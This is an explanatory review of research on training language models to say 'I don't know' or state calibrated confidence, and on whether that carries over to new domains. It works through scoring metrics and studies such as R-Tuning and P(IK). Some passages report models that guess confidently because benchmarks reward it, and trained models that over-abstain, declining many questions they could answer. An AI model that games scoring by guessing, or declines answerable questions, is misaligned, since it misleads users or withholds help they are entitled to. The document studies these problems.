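# Does training a language model to say "I don't know" carry over to new domains and tasks?

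## What abstention and calibration training is, and how transfer is measured

A language model asked a factual question that its training text never covered usually answers anyway, and the wrong answer reads much like a right one. Researchers train models in two behaviours meant to reduce the harm. In abstention, the model declines to answer, typically with "I don't know", because it lacks the knowledge or the question has no answer. In calibration, the model states its confidence alongside its answer, and training aims to make that confidence match its accuracy, so that answers stated at 70% are right about 70% of the time. The training data usually consist of short questions with known answers. Transfer is the extent to which the behaviour also appears in other domains or tasks, such as medicine after training on trivia, or a page-long biography after one-line answers.

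Researchers disagree about the answer. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of work on abstention, set two findings side by side: the inventors of R-Tuning, a method that trains models on data containing refusals, argued that the skill is independent of the task, while another group found that such training struggled to generalise across domains and models. Two years later Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, still treated it as unsettled whether a model's ability to judge its own answers is one general skill or a separate one for each task. (Wen and colleagues also count refusals of harmful requests as abstention. Those have to do with safety rules and not with gaps in knowledge, and the word has the narrower sense here.)

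### Why models guess

The habit begins in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. The model can learn spelling and grammar because they follow patterns, but a private person's birthday doesn't. If the text mentions the birthday once or never, the model can't work it out from the rest of the text, yet a sentence that begins "She was born on" still has to continue with a date. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a bound. In a simplified setting, a pretrained model's rate of false answers is at least roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts occur once, we should expect false answers on at least 20% of birthdays, even when the text contains no errors. The argument relies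 on the model's probabilities over pieces of text being roughly calibrated, which pretraining tends to bring about, and this is a different property from stating an honest percentage to a user.

Later stages of training could repair this, and partly do. But developers judge models largely by benchmark scores, and most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint that preceded the article, reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

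OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the same research, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of them and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% and got 24% right and 75% wrong. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, though it was wrong almost three times as often.

Human ratings also encourage confident answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model trained on people's ratings scores the language model's responses. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the reward model inherits the raters' preference for confident, fluent answers over hedged ones. Reinforcement learning can also worsen calibration. The same preprint reproduces OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model's probabilities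 matched its accuracy well after pretraining but not after reinforcement learning.

Penalties for errors change the arithmetic. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

$$p - L(1-p),$$

which exceeds zero only when p > L/(1 + L). A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50%, a penalty of 3 above 75%, a penalty of 9 above 90%. Ordinary accuracy scoring has L = 0, so the threshold is zero and abstaining never pays. Kalai and colleagues tried writing the scoring rule into each SimpleQA question, with four leading models of 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). The models abstained more as the stakes rose, but not nearly enough. With errors priced at 3 or 9 points all four finished below zero, so abstaining on every question would have earned a better score. A model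 can take account of the price of an error and still have a poor idea of which of its answers are errors.

The same experiment included a crude remedy that needs no training, in which the model generates two answers independently and abstains if they disagree. This cut errors for all four models. Much of the training data for abstention and calibration also relies on whether independently generated answers agree.

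### How the training data come about

Training usually starts with a set of questions with known answers. Researchers ask the model they want to train each question, often several times, then grade the answers or check how far they agree, and write a target response based on the result. Suppose the model gives the same correct answer all ten times when asked for the capital of Burkina Faso. The target is that answer, perhaps with "confidence: 100%". Asked ten times for the birth year of a minor painter, the model gives six different years, and the correct one comes up twice. The target is then "I don't know" for abstention training, or an answer with "confidence: 20%" for confidence training. Supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example questions with target responses, then makes the model more likely to produce the targets. Researchers often call the abstention version refusal-aware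 fine-tuning, because the targets for questions the model got wrong now express ignorance or doubt.

The labels apply only to the model they were made for. A question that a small model gets wrong may be easy for a large one, so training the large one to decline it would be a mistake. Supplying the correct answers to unknown questions can also cause problems. Wen and colleagues report several studies in which fine-tuning on facts absent from pretraining raised the risk of fabrication.

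Grading a model's answers and measuring their agreement can give quite different training targets. If the model names the same wrong year nine times out of ten, its agreement is 90% while its accuracy is at most 10%. Agreement needs no answer key, but it measures consistency, and consistent answers are often, but not always, true. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) states that its training encourages a model to report how consistent its answers are with one another, and does not try to make the answers more accurate.

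In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own responses instead of written targets. A rule scores each response, for instance by ranking a right answer above an abstention and an abstention above a wrong answer, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Whoever designs the rule chooses the penalty L.

Neither method determines what the model learns. It may learn to link "I don't know" to some internal signal of its own uncertainty, or to particular topics, such as minor painters. Both habits fit the training set, but only the first would help with a question about drug interactions.

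### Scores for stated confidence

Three scores come up repeatedly, and one example can illustrate all three. Suppose a model gives ten answers. It states 90% confidence in five of them, and three are right. It states 50% confidence in the other five, and two are right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain the ideal it measures against: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. To compute the error, one sorts the N answers into M bins by confidence and takes

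$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where acc is the share of right answers in a bin and conf the average confidence in it. In the example the 90% bin has accuracy 0.6, a gap of 0.3, and the 50% bin has accuracy 0.4, a gap of 0.1. Each holds half the answers, so ECE = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20. Lower is better.

The Brier score works answer by answer, as the mean squared difference between the stated confidence c and the outcome z, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

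$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-z_i)^2.$$

A right answer at 90% adds 0.01 to the sum, a wrong one at 90% adds 0.81, and any answer at 50% adds 0.25. The total is 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 5 × 0.25 = 2.90, and dividing by the 10 answers gives a Brier score of 0.29. Again, lower is better.

AUROC measures discrimination, that is, how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

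$$\text{AUROC}=P(c_{\text{right}}>c_{\text{wrong}})+\tfrac12 P(c_{\text{right}}=c_{\text{wrong}}).$$

Five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 9 pairs, the wrong answer has it in 4, and 12 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC = (9 + 6)/25 = 0.60. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. Some papers, such as *ConfTuner* (2025), instead define AUROC as the integral of the true-positive rate over the false-positive rate, which gives the same number.

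Now change only the numbers the model states, and leave its answers alone.

| Confidence stated for the two groups | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| 60% and 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 50% for every answer | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In the middle row, calibration is perfect but discrimination is unchanged, because the model has lowered its confidence without getting better at telling which answers are wrong. In the bottom row, ECE is still perfect even though the confidence carries no information. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also warns about this case. The Brier score falls in both rows because it combines calibration and discrimination. The 0.29 in the top row is the sum of 0.05 for miscalibration and 0.24 for the uncertainty that remains within each group. A better Brier score therefore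 does not prove better discrimination either.

*Just how sure are you?* (2026) compares ways of getting honest confidence from models that answer medical questions about images. On one benchmark, a method named SteerConf had low ECE, but its AUROC was 0.693 on one model and 0.705 on another, compared with 0.926 and 0.884 for the paper's own method. SteerConf had moved nearly all its confidences towards the average accuracy on the dataset. This is a particular problem in tests of transfer, because a model that learned to say "about 60%" on its training questions will look calibrated on any new subject where it happens to get 60% right.

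Conversely, *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that some open models, including versions of Qwen3 and Gemma-3, had confidence scores that ranked right and wrong answers well but were far from the models' actual accuracy. This problem is less serious, since a simple rescaling can lower ECE without changing the ranking.

ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) uses ten bins of equal width, while *Know When You're Wrong* uses ten bins with equal numbers of answers. The two methods can give different values for the same data, so it is safer to compare ECE within one paper than between papers.

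### Kinds of shift

A test set can differ from the training data in several ways, and an experiment often changes more than one at once.

- **Subject.** The questions move from, say, general knowledge to law. The model's accuracy usually changes with the subject, so a confidence level that was right before may be wrong now.
- **Question format.** Multiple-choice questions can give way to open ones, or answerable questions to ones without an answer.
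- **Answer length.** A paragraph holds many separate claims, and one "I don't know" or one percentage can no longer cover them all.
- **Task.** The model has to solve a maths problem or operate software instead of recalling a fact, so its errors come from somewhere else.
- **Language.** Both the model's knowledge and its habits of hedging may be weaker outside the language of training.

An experiment that predates chat models shows that learning when to abstain transfers better the more the new data resemble the training data. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained a question-answering model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on mixtures of SQuAD and unfamiliar datasets. When the model assigned probability 0.6 to its answer, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% of the time on unfamiliar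 questions. They then trained a small separate classifier on SQuAD and one other dataset to predict the model's errors, and tested it on a dataset it had not seen. With accuracy held at 80%, the system could answer 56% of questions, compared with 48% when it relied on the model's own probabilities. The gains were largest when the datasets resembled each other, such as two that both used web snippets. Training the classifier on any of the other datasets helped little with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

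Kamath and colleagues also found that recognising an unanswerable question is a different skill from foreseeing one's own mistakes. Adding unanswerable questions to the model's training left its selective answering practically unchanged, and a threshold on confidence barely beat a trivial baseline at spotting them. So the change from "the model lacks the answer" to "there is no answer" counts as a real shift, even if the response in both cases is "I don't know". (Their "AUC" is the area under a curve of error against the share of questions answered, for which lower is better. It should not be confused with AUROC.)

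### Two models that both abstain more

Abstention requires its own metrics. Suppose the untrained model would answer K of N questions correctly. After training, the model answers some of the N questions and declines the others.

- The abstention rate is the number declined divided by N. Coverage is the rest, the share answered.
- Accuracy on answered questions is the number of right answers divided by the number of answers given.
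- Over-abstention is the share of the K questions that the trained model now declines.
- Abstention recall is the share of the other N − K questions that it declines, as it should.

Suppose a model without abstention training answers 100 questions from a domain absent from the training data and gets 60 right. Model A has learned to say "I don't know" more often and declines a random half of the questions, on average 30 it would have got right and 20 it would have missed. Model B declines 5 of the 60 it would have got right and 35 of the 40 it would have missed.

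| | Untrained | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / declined | 60 / 40 / 0 | 30 / 20 / 50 | 55 / 5 / 40 |
| Abstention rate | 0% | 50% | 40% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 60% | 60% | 92% |
| Over-abstention | 0% | 50% | 8% |
| Abstention recall | 0% | 50% | 88% |
| AUROC of the decision to answer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Points if an error costs 1 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| Points if an error costs 3 | −60 | −30 | 40 |

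In the AUROC row, an answer counts as high confidence and a declined question as low confidence. For declined questions, the untrained model's answer is used in place of the one the trained model would have given.

A ranks above B on abstention rate alone, and it halves the number of wrong answers, from 40 to 20. But A has only carried over the phrase "I don't know", while B has carried over knowledge of its own limits. The penalised score does not reliably show this difference. A scores worse than the untrained model when each error loses 1 point, but better when each error loses 3, because at 60% accuracy every answer then loses points on average and even random abstention raises the score. Accuracy on answered questions does reveal A's failure, since abstaining at random leaves that accuracy unchanged.

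Wen and colleagues cite two studies of over-abstention, in which supervised fine-tuning made models more conservative and increased incorrect refusals. Over-abstention is especially hard to spot on unfamiliar material, where caution looks appropriate. A model might decline whatever seems foreign to its training data, and its abstention rate would then rise just where a researcher hopes it will. Kamath and colleagues pointed out that blanket refusal would throw away many correct answers, since their model still got between 40% and 50% right on most of the unfamiliar datasets.

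As the example shows, any claim of transfer must compare the trained model with an untrained baseline on the same new questions, because the model may have discriminated well there before training. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* does this by reporting every effect as a paired change from before to after fine-tuning. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) adds a stricter control, a copy of the model trained on shuffled confidence targets. This copy practices stating confidence, but its targets have no true link to the questions, so its gains cannot come from self-knowledge.

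Transfer requires better discrimination on the new data, as well as a better abstention rate or ECE. AUROC measures discrimination when the model states its confidence. When the model only answers or abstains, the measure is accuracy on the questions it answers, read together with coverage, because a model can reach high accuracy by answering only a few of the easiest questions.

Training must also preserve accuracy on answerable questions. In the example, the 60 questions that the untrained model got right can stand in for the answerable ones. A still answers 30 of them correctly, and B answers 55. If a test set deliberately includes questions without answers, accuracy is the share of the remaining questions that the model answers correctly. Accuracy can fall because the model abstains too often or because training damaged its earlier abilities. Counting the right, wrong and declined answers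 on those questions distinguishes the two.

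## Early tests: confidence trained on trivia or arithmetic and tried on other tasks

Between 2020 and 2022, three groups trained some form of confidence on one kind of question and tested it on another. Their models were small or had no training as chat assistants, so the numbers are a poor guide to current systems, but later researchers have often copied or challenged the experimental designs.

### One threshold for two kinds of question

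Kamath and colleagues separated answering questions from judging the answers. The answering model was BERT, an early language model from Google, trained on SQuAD to pick answers out of a given passage. BERT gives every candidate answer a probability, so the simplest policy is to answer when the top probability exceeds a threshold and abstain otherwise.

Answering only when the top probability passes a threshold works well as long as all the questions are of one kind. BERT's top probability was lower on unfamiliar questions than on SQuAD, but it didn't drop far enough, so at a probability of 0.6 its answers to unfamiliar questions were less accurate. When the two kinds are mixed, doubtful answers to unfamiliar questions pass the threshold while sounder answers to SQuAD questions fall below it. A calibration error that differs between two domains therefore makes the probability worse at separating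 right answers from wrong ones once the domains are mixed. When Kamath and colleagues varied the proportions, the trained judge had almost no advantage over the top probability on pure SQuAD or on purely unfamiliar questions, but a clear advantage on mixtures.

The judge was a random forest, a set of decision trees whose predictions are combined. Its seven inputs were the length of the passage, the length of BERT's answer, and BERT's five highest probabilities. It was trained on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from one other dataset. The table gives averages over the 20 ways of pairing that other dataset with an unseen one.

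| Who decides when to abstain | Questions answered at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| BERT's top probability | 48.2% |
| The same, after training BERT on the other dataset too | 51.8% |
| Judge trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% |
| Judge trained on SQuAD and the other dataset | 56.1% |
| A perfect judge of BERT's answers | 74.9% |

About 70% of the judge's gain over BERT's top probability required no unfamiliar data. Exposure to another dataset added 2.4 points, but the judge still fell far short of a perfect one. Without passage length as an input, coverage fell from 56.1% to 51.7%. Passages differ greatly in length between datasets, so the judge may have worked partly by recognising which dataset a question came from.

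Two years later, *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (2022) still called the top probability a "simple yet strong baseline", based on questions like those in training. But in the same paper, for a model trained on SQuAD, the area under the error-coverage curve (lower is better) rose from 6.71 on SQuAD to an average of 46.73 on other datasets. Part of that rise comes from the model getting more questions wrong.

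### Stated percentages for arithmetic

Kamath's judge left BERT unchanged. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) instead trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, to write down its own confidence. They chose arithmetic because GPT-3's strengths there differ so much from a person's that imitating human expressions of doubt wouldn't help. Their test suite, CalibratedMath, has 21 kinds of task, divided into sub-tasks by number of digits and number format.

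For each sub-task in the training set, Lin and colleagues sampled 100 questions, had GPT-3 answer them, and used the share it got right as the confidence target for all 100. If GPT-3 answers 19% of one kind of sum correctly, every sum of that kind gets "Confidence: 19%", including the ones it got right. The researchers acknowledged this flaw, noting that 10 × 10 = 100 might get a low target because most two-digit multiplications are hard for GPT-3.

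The training questions covered addition, subtraction and related tasks such as rounding. The "Multiply-divide" test set used other operations and was somewhat harder. The "Multi-answer" test set had questions with many right answers, such as naming any prime below 208. GPT-3 was much more accurate on the Multi-answer questions (median accuracy across tasks was 65%, against 21% in training), so a calibrated model had to raise its confidence on material it had never seen. In the table, calibration error means expected calibration error (ECE), computed over bins with equal numbers of answers.

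| Source of confidence | Multi-answer: Brier / calibration error | Multiply-divide: Brier / calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to state a percentage | 0.220 / 0.164 | 0.155 / 0.190 |
| Untrained, probability of its own answer | 0.374 / 0.337 | 0.104 / 0.094 |
| Trained to label its answer true or false, probability of "true" | 0.337 / 0.384 | 0.117 / 0.071 |
| One constant, the best for the training set | 0.341 / 0.311 | 0.153 / 0.085 |

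On Multi-answer questions, the percentages the model was trained to state did best. The untrained model's probabilities did badly there because a model can be sure that its answer is a prime but spread its probability over dozens of primes, so each one gets a low probability. On Multiply-divide questions, which have only one right answer, the untrained model's probabilities did clearly better than the trained percentages, which did no better than giving the same percentage every time.

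On Multi-answer, the trained model's percentages carried some information about which answers were right, but a better-chosen constant would also have achieved most of the improvement from 0.341. The constant's calibration error is the gap between it and the real accuracy, 0.311, which contributes 0.311² ≈ 0.097 to its Brier score. A constant set to exactly the right accuracy would therefore have scored 0.341 − 0.097 = 0.244, and no constant could have scored lower. The trained model scored 0.220. On Multiply-divide, the same calculation gives 0.146 for the best constant, slightly better than the trained model's 0.155.

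The result also depended on which confidence levels the training set contained. When Lin and colleagues trained instead on Multiply-divide, where GPT-3 is seldom right and targets above 50% barely occur, calibration error on Multi-answer questions rose from 0.164 to 0.407, no better than always stating the same confidence. GPT-3 seemed able to state only percentages it had seen in training. Lin and colleagues also noted that the content and format of their questions "did not shift much", and nobody had yet tested subjects such as history or biology.

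### P(IK): from trivia to cloze, sums and code

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tested a wider transfer. They trained models to predict, before answering, the probability that they would answer correctly, which they called P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. If 20 were right, the training data included 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The target was therefore a probability for each question, whereas CalibratedMath used an average for each question type. The prediction came from a small extra output attached to the model, and training adjusted the whole model along with it. Early experiments with having the model state a percentage in words showed no major gains.

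They then tested the trivia-trained predictor on other tasks. LAMBADA asks the model to supply a missing word in a passage. GSM8K contains maths word problems for schoolchildren. The code task asks for short Python functions, which are checked by running tests. A question counts as known if more than half of the model's samples were right. The figures are for the largest model, which has 52 billion parameters.

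| Test task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on all but GSM8K | Brier, trained on trivia only | Brier, trained on all but GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

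On arithmetic, the predictor still ranked the sums well, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. Its AUROC of 0.928 was higher than on trivia itself, yet its Brier score was more than four times what training on arithmetic achieves. Rescaling the probabilities could largely fix this, given some graded sums. On LAMBADA, both ranking and calibration were poor. The AUROC was not far above chance, which rescaling can't fix, and the Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 one gets by always saying 50%. The predictor had given nearly every LAMBADA question a low score.

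On Python functions and GSM8K, the Brier scores look respectable compared with the trivia score, but the AUROCs are below 0.7. Kadavath and colleagues warn that the GSM8K Brier score is misleading, because the model fails most of those problems and can score well by giving low confidence to nearly all of them. The same may be true of the Python task.

Most of the improvement from training on several tasks isn't evidence of transfer, because the predictor was now tested on arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python after training on them. The improvement on those tasks shows how much the trivia-only predictor had been missing. Only GSM8K was new to both predictors, and there the AUROC rose from 0.624 to 0.752. This is a real gain from more varied training, although the added arithmetic may account for much of it. Calibration on GSM8K also improved, but the predictor went from mostly underconfident to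 overconfident.

Across models from 800 million to 52 billion parameters, the AUROC of the predictor trained only on trivia also generally rose with model size on LAMBADA, arithmetic and code.

### An inner signal, or a record of weak topics?

A predictor that scores well on trivia may have learned either to detect the model's uncertainty or to recognise topics the model is bad at. The 2022 papers contain evidence for each.

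Every question in a CalibratedMath sub-task has the same target, so the training doesn't reward GPT-3 for telling right answers from wrong ones within a sub-task. Lin and colleagues stopped training after about 2,700 examples, beyond which GPT-3 still got closer to these targets but its scores on individual answers no longer improved. To test whether crude cues could explain the result, they fitted a simple statistical model to the number of digits, the operation and the number format. A version of GPT-3 trained to choose among five confidence labels clearly beat this model on Multiply-divide (Brier score 0.127 against 0.177), but only just on Multi-answer (0.290 against 0.297). Their better evidence for an inner signal is that GPT-3 came close to the fine-tuned version with 50 worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. Fifty examples cover a tiny part of the tasks, so GPT-3 probably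 already had some relevant representation.

P(IK) changed with the information in the prompt, so it didn't depend only on the question's topic. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the 52-billion-parameter model gave itself an 18% chance of knowing the answer. This rose to 78% when the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question, though the confidence training had never included such articles. Hints towards a GSM8K solution raised the score, misleading hints raised it less, and hints from a different problem lowered it. An article containing the answer makes a question easier for any reader, so this doesn't prove that the score reflects the model's own knowledge rather than how easy the question is in general.

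Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, reflects the model's own knowledge or just the general difficulty of the question. They compared two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data on trivia questions that only one of them got right. If P(IK) measured only difficulty, each model would score the two groups of questions alike. Model A averaged 0.463 on the questions only it could answer and 0.408 on those only B could. Model B averaged 0.477 on its own and 0.409 on A's. Each model scored its own questions higher, but only by about 0.06. In a second test, they trained each model to predict the other's successes. Model B learned to predict A's as well as A did (AUROC 0.863 for both), while A was somewhat worse than B at predicting B's (0.846 against 0.872).

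Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, found that capable models readily learn to predict whether other models' answers are correct without access to those models' internals, and disputed the link Kadavath and colleagues drew between confidence and self-knowledge. They also found that a classifier on top of a frozen model usually transfers poorly, and that adjusting the model's own features with about 1,000 graded answers works better.

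Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, had better results with frozen models. They took the activations of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters at the end of a trivia question, before any answer, and drew a line from the average for questions the model would get wrong to the average for those it would get right. A new question's position along that line predicted success on birth years, the countries of cities and simple sums, and did so much better than the models' stated confidence. A classifier that saw only the text of the question was slightly better on trivia but much worse elsewhere, as one would expect if it had learned to go by topic. Questions that a model answered with "I don't know" unprompted tended to lie towards the "wrong" end of the line. On GSM8K, however, the method was close to chance, and P(IK) had done almost as badly.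 Kapoor and colleagues may have reached a different result partly because they read only the last layer, whereas the best layer here was usually between the middle and the end.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter control. It compared classifiers trained to predict a model's correctness from its own activations with classifiers trained on the activations of other models of similar size. On complete test sets, a model's own activations gave little or no advantage. The models agreed about 80% of the time on which factual questions they got right, so one model's activations could be used to predict another's correctness. On the questions where the models disagreed, the same kind of comparison Kadavath and colleagues had made, a model's own activations were better by about 5% for factual questions and no better for maths. So a model's activations contain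 a little information about its factual recall that other models' activations lack, but most of what these classifiers predict could also be predicted from a similar model.

The internal signal behind a model's trained confidence also may not track whether its answer is correct. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) found that trained confidence follows a model's accuracy on questions close to the training questions, but follows the consistency of its outputs on questions further away. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had found that a model's sampled trivia answers vary less when it knows the answer. On code, this cue weakened as models got larger, because larger models write many different correct programs.

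## Models taught to say "I don't know" on short factual questions

Kadavath and colleagues trained predictors that produced a number alongside the answers. From late 2023, several groups instead trained the responses themselves, so that a model would decline a question it couldn't answer, or add that it was unsure. They mostly used the first two generations of Meta's Llama models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, so their results are dated and current systems may behave differently. Researchers still use the method, however. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) adopted R-Tuning, one of the earliest versions, for models that look up documents, citing its broad adoption.

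### R-Tuning, step by step

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) argued that ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to guess, because the training targets include answers the model never learned in pretraining.

1. The model answers every training question once, before any fine-tuning. One of the questions asks which country Georgi Parvanov is a citizen of.
2. A program compares each answer with the key. If the model says Bulgaria, the question joins the "certain" set, and if it says anything else, the "uncertain" set.
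3. Each question keeps its correct answer as the target. After the answer comes a follow-up question, "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?", and then "I am sure" for the certain set or "I am unsure" for the uncertain set.
4. The model trains on all of this for one pass. Only the answer and the expression of certainty count towards the loss.

At test time, the model answers, receives the same follow-up question, and completes the words "I am". Zhang and colleagues count the original question as answered if the model completes the phrase with "sure".

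In a variant closer to plain abstention, the target for an uncertain question is just one of 16 phrases such as "It is impossible to know". Another variant labels questions without using an answer key. The model answers each question ten times, and the half of the questions with the most varied answers are labeled "I am unsure". On subjects absent from training, this second variant beat the main method at all three model sizes on one dataset and at one size on the other, so agreement between sampled answers was about as good a source of labels as an answer key.

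### Familiar and held-out subjects

To test whether the training carried over to new subjects, Zhang and colleagues split two datasets by domain. ParaRel has short factual questions in 31 domains, and MMLU has four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. They trained on questions from the first half of the domains, then tested on new questions from that half and on questions from the other half. In another experiment, they trained on five datasets together, including ParaRel, MMLU and HotpotQA, and tested on HaluEval, which was not one of the five.

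Their measure is average precision. One sorts the answers by confidence and takes

$$\text{AP}=\sum_{k=1}^{n}(R_k-R_{k-1})\,P_k,$$

where P_k is the share of right answers among the k most confident ones, and R_k is the share of all right answers that those k include. A perfect ordering scores 100%. An uninformative ordering scores roughly the model's accuracy, so average precision goes up when the model answers better as well as when it ranks its answers better. In the table, each cell gives R-Tuning's score and then that of a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way on the same questions.

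| Test questions | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, familiar domains | 93.2 / 92.9 | 93.6 / 93.3 | 94.4 / 94.0 |
| ParaRel, held-out domains | 69.4 / 68.4 | 74.6 / 78.1 | 77.3 / 64.1 |
| MMLU, familiar subjects | 25.0 / 24.2 | 59.1 / 58.2 | 68.9 / 51.9 |
| MMLU, held-out subjects | 24.8 / 26.1 | 68.7 / 66.4 | 77.4 / 67.4 |
| HaluEval, after training on five datasets | 73.9 / 72.1 | 77.2 / 76.2 | 80.4 / 75.7 |

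Zhang and colleagues concluded from these results that declining is a "meta-skill" that doesn't depend on the task, but the table supports a weaker claim. The largest model gained 13 points on held-out ParaRel domains and 10 on held-out MMLU subjects, while the two smaller models each gained on one dataset and lost on the other. The smallest model was guessing on MMLU, where chance gives 25%. All three models gained on HaluEval, but only the largest gained more than two points. HaluEval questions come with a supporting passage, as HotpotQA questions do.

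Some of the gain also comes from more correct answers. In the variant without an answer key, the 13-billion-parameter model got 48.4% of held-out ParaRel questions right, against 40.8% for ordinary fine-tuning with a majority vote over ten answers. Because the comparison is with a fine-tuned model, the table doesn't show how well the model's own probabilities would have ranked its answers before fine-tuning.

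### How many good answers the model gave up

For the variant that replaces answers with phrases of ignorance, Zhang and colleagues report the untrained model's accuracy on the whole test set and on the questions the trained model answered. These two figures and the share of questions answered are enough to calculate over-abstention and abstention recall. The next table gives both measures for the 13-billion-parameter model, along with the AUROC of the decision to answer, computed as in the Model A and Model B example.

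| Test questions | Share answered | Over-abstention | Abstention recall | AUROC of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, familiar domains | 44% | 17% | 84% | 0.84 |
| ParaRel, held-out domains | 30% | 40% | 86% | 0.73 |
| MMLU, familiar subjects | 43% | 43% | 68% | 0.62 |
| MMLU, held-out subjects | 48% | 37% | 65% | 0.64 |

On held-out ParaRel domains, the model still declined 86% of the questions it would have got wrong. It also declined 40% of those it would have got right, more than twice the proportion on familiar domains. The model was therefore more cautious on new material, but it kept some ability to tell the two groups of questions apart, with an AUROC of 0.73, well above chance. On MMLU, new subjects made little difference, though the model was only modestly good at telling the groups apart even on familiar subjects, partly because a model that guesses among four options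 gets some questions right by luck.

On held-out MMLU subjects, the 7-billion-parameter model declined almost at random, with an AUROC of 0.54. It answered 13% of the questions and declined 82% of those it would have got right. Its accuracy was 56% on the questions it answered, compared with 31% for the untrained model on all questions. This looks like a success if one ignores how few questions the trained model answered.

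Zhang and colleagues also tried a training objective that lets the model settle on either the correct answer or "unknown", whichever it already assigns the higher probability. On held-out ParaRel domains, the largest model answered 56% of the questions instead of 30%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 76% to 60%. They saw no way to fine-tune a model for both high accuracy and a high answer rate, because its knowledge is limited.

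The models' ability to separate questions they could answer from those they couldn't did transfer, but it may not reflect self-knowledge. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each training question five times, and its answers varied more on the questions the Llama models had got wrong in 13 of 15 combinations of dataset and model. Those questions were therefore generally harder, so the models may have learned to recognize difficulty rather than the limits of their own knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues tested the same alternative explanation for P(IK).

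R-Tuning's most quoted result comes from questions that have no answer. Some contradict common sense, such as why mice can catch cats, and others are about invented things, such as the lifespan of a creature called the Leogoteo. The trained models declined 87% to 99% of these questions, while the untrained models declined 2% to 28%, although they were explicitly allowed to do so. The experiment included no answerable questions in the same style, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%. One of the three sources of questions, SelfAware, contains 2,337 answerable questions, but Zhang and colleagues used only its 1,032 unanswerable ones.

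### Where to draw the line between known and unknown

R-Tuning's main version sorts each question into one of two sets based on a single answer. Two other groups sampled ten answers to each question in TriviaQA. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, counted a question as known if at least one of the ten answers was right. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, required all ten to be right. A model that gets a question right five times in ten would be trained to answer it under the first rule and to decline under the second.

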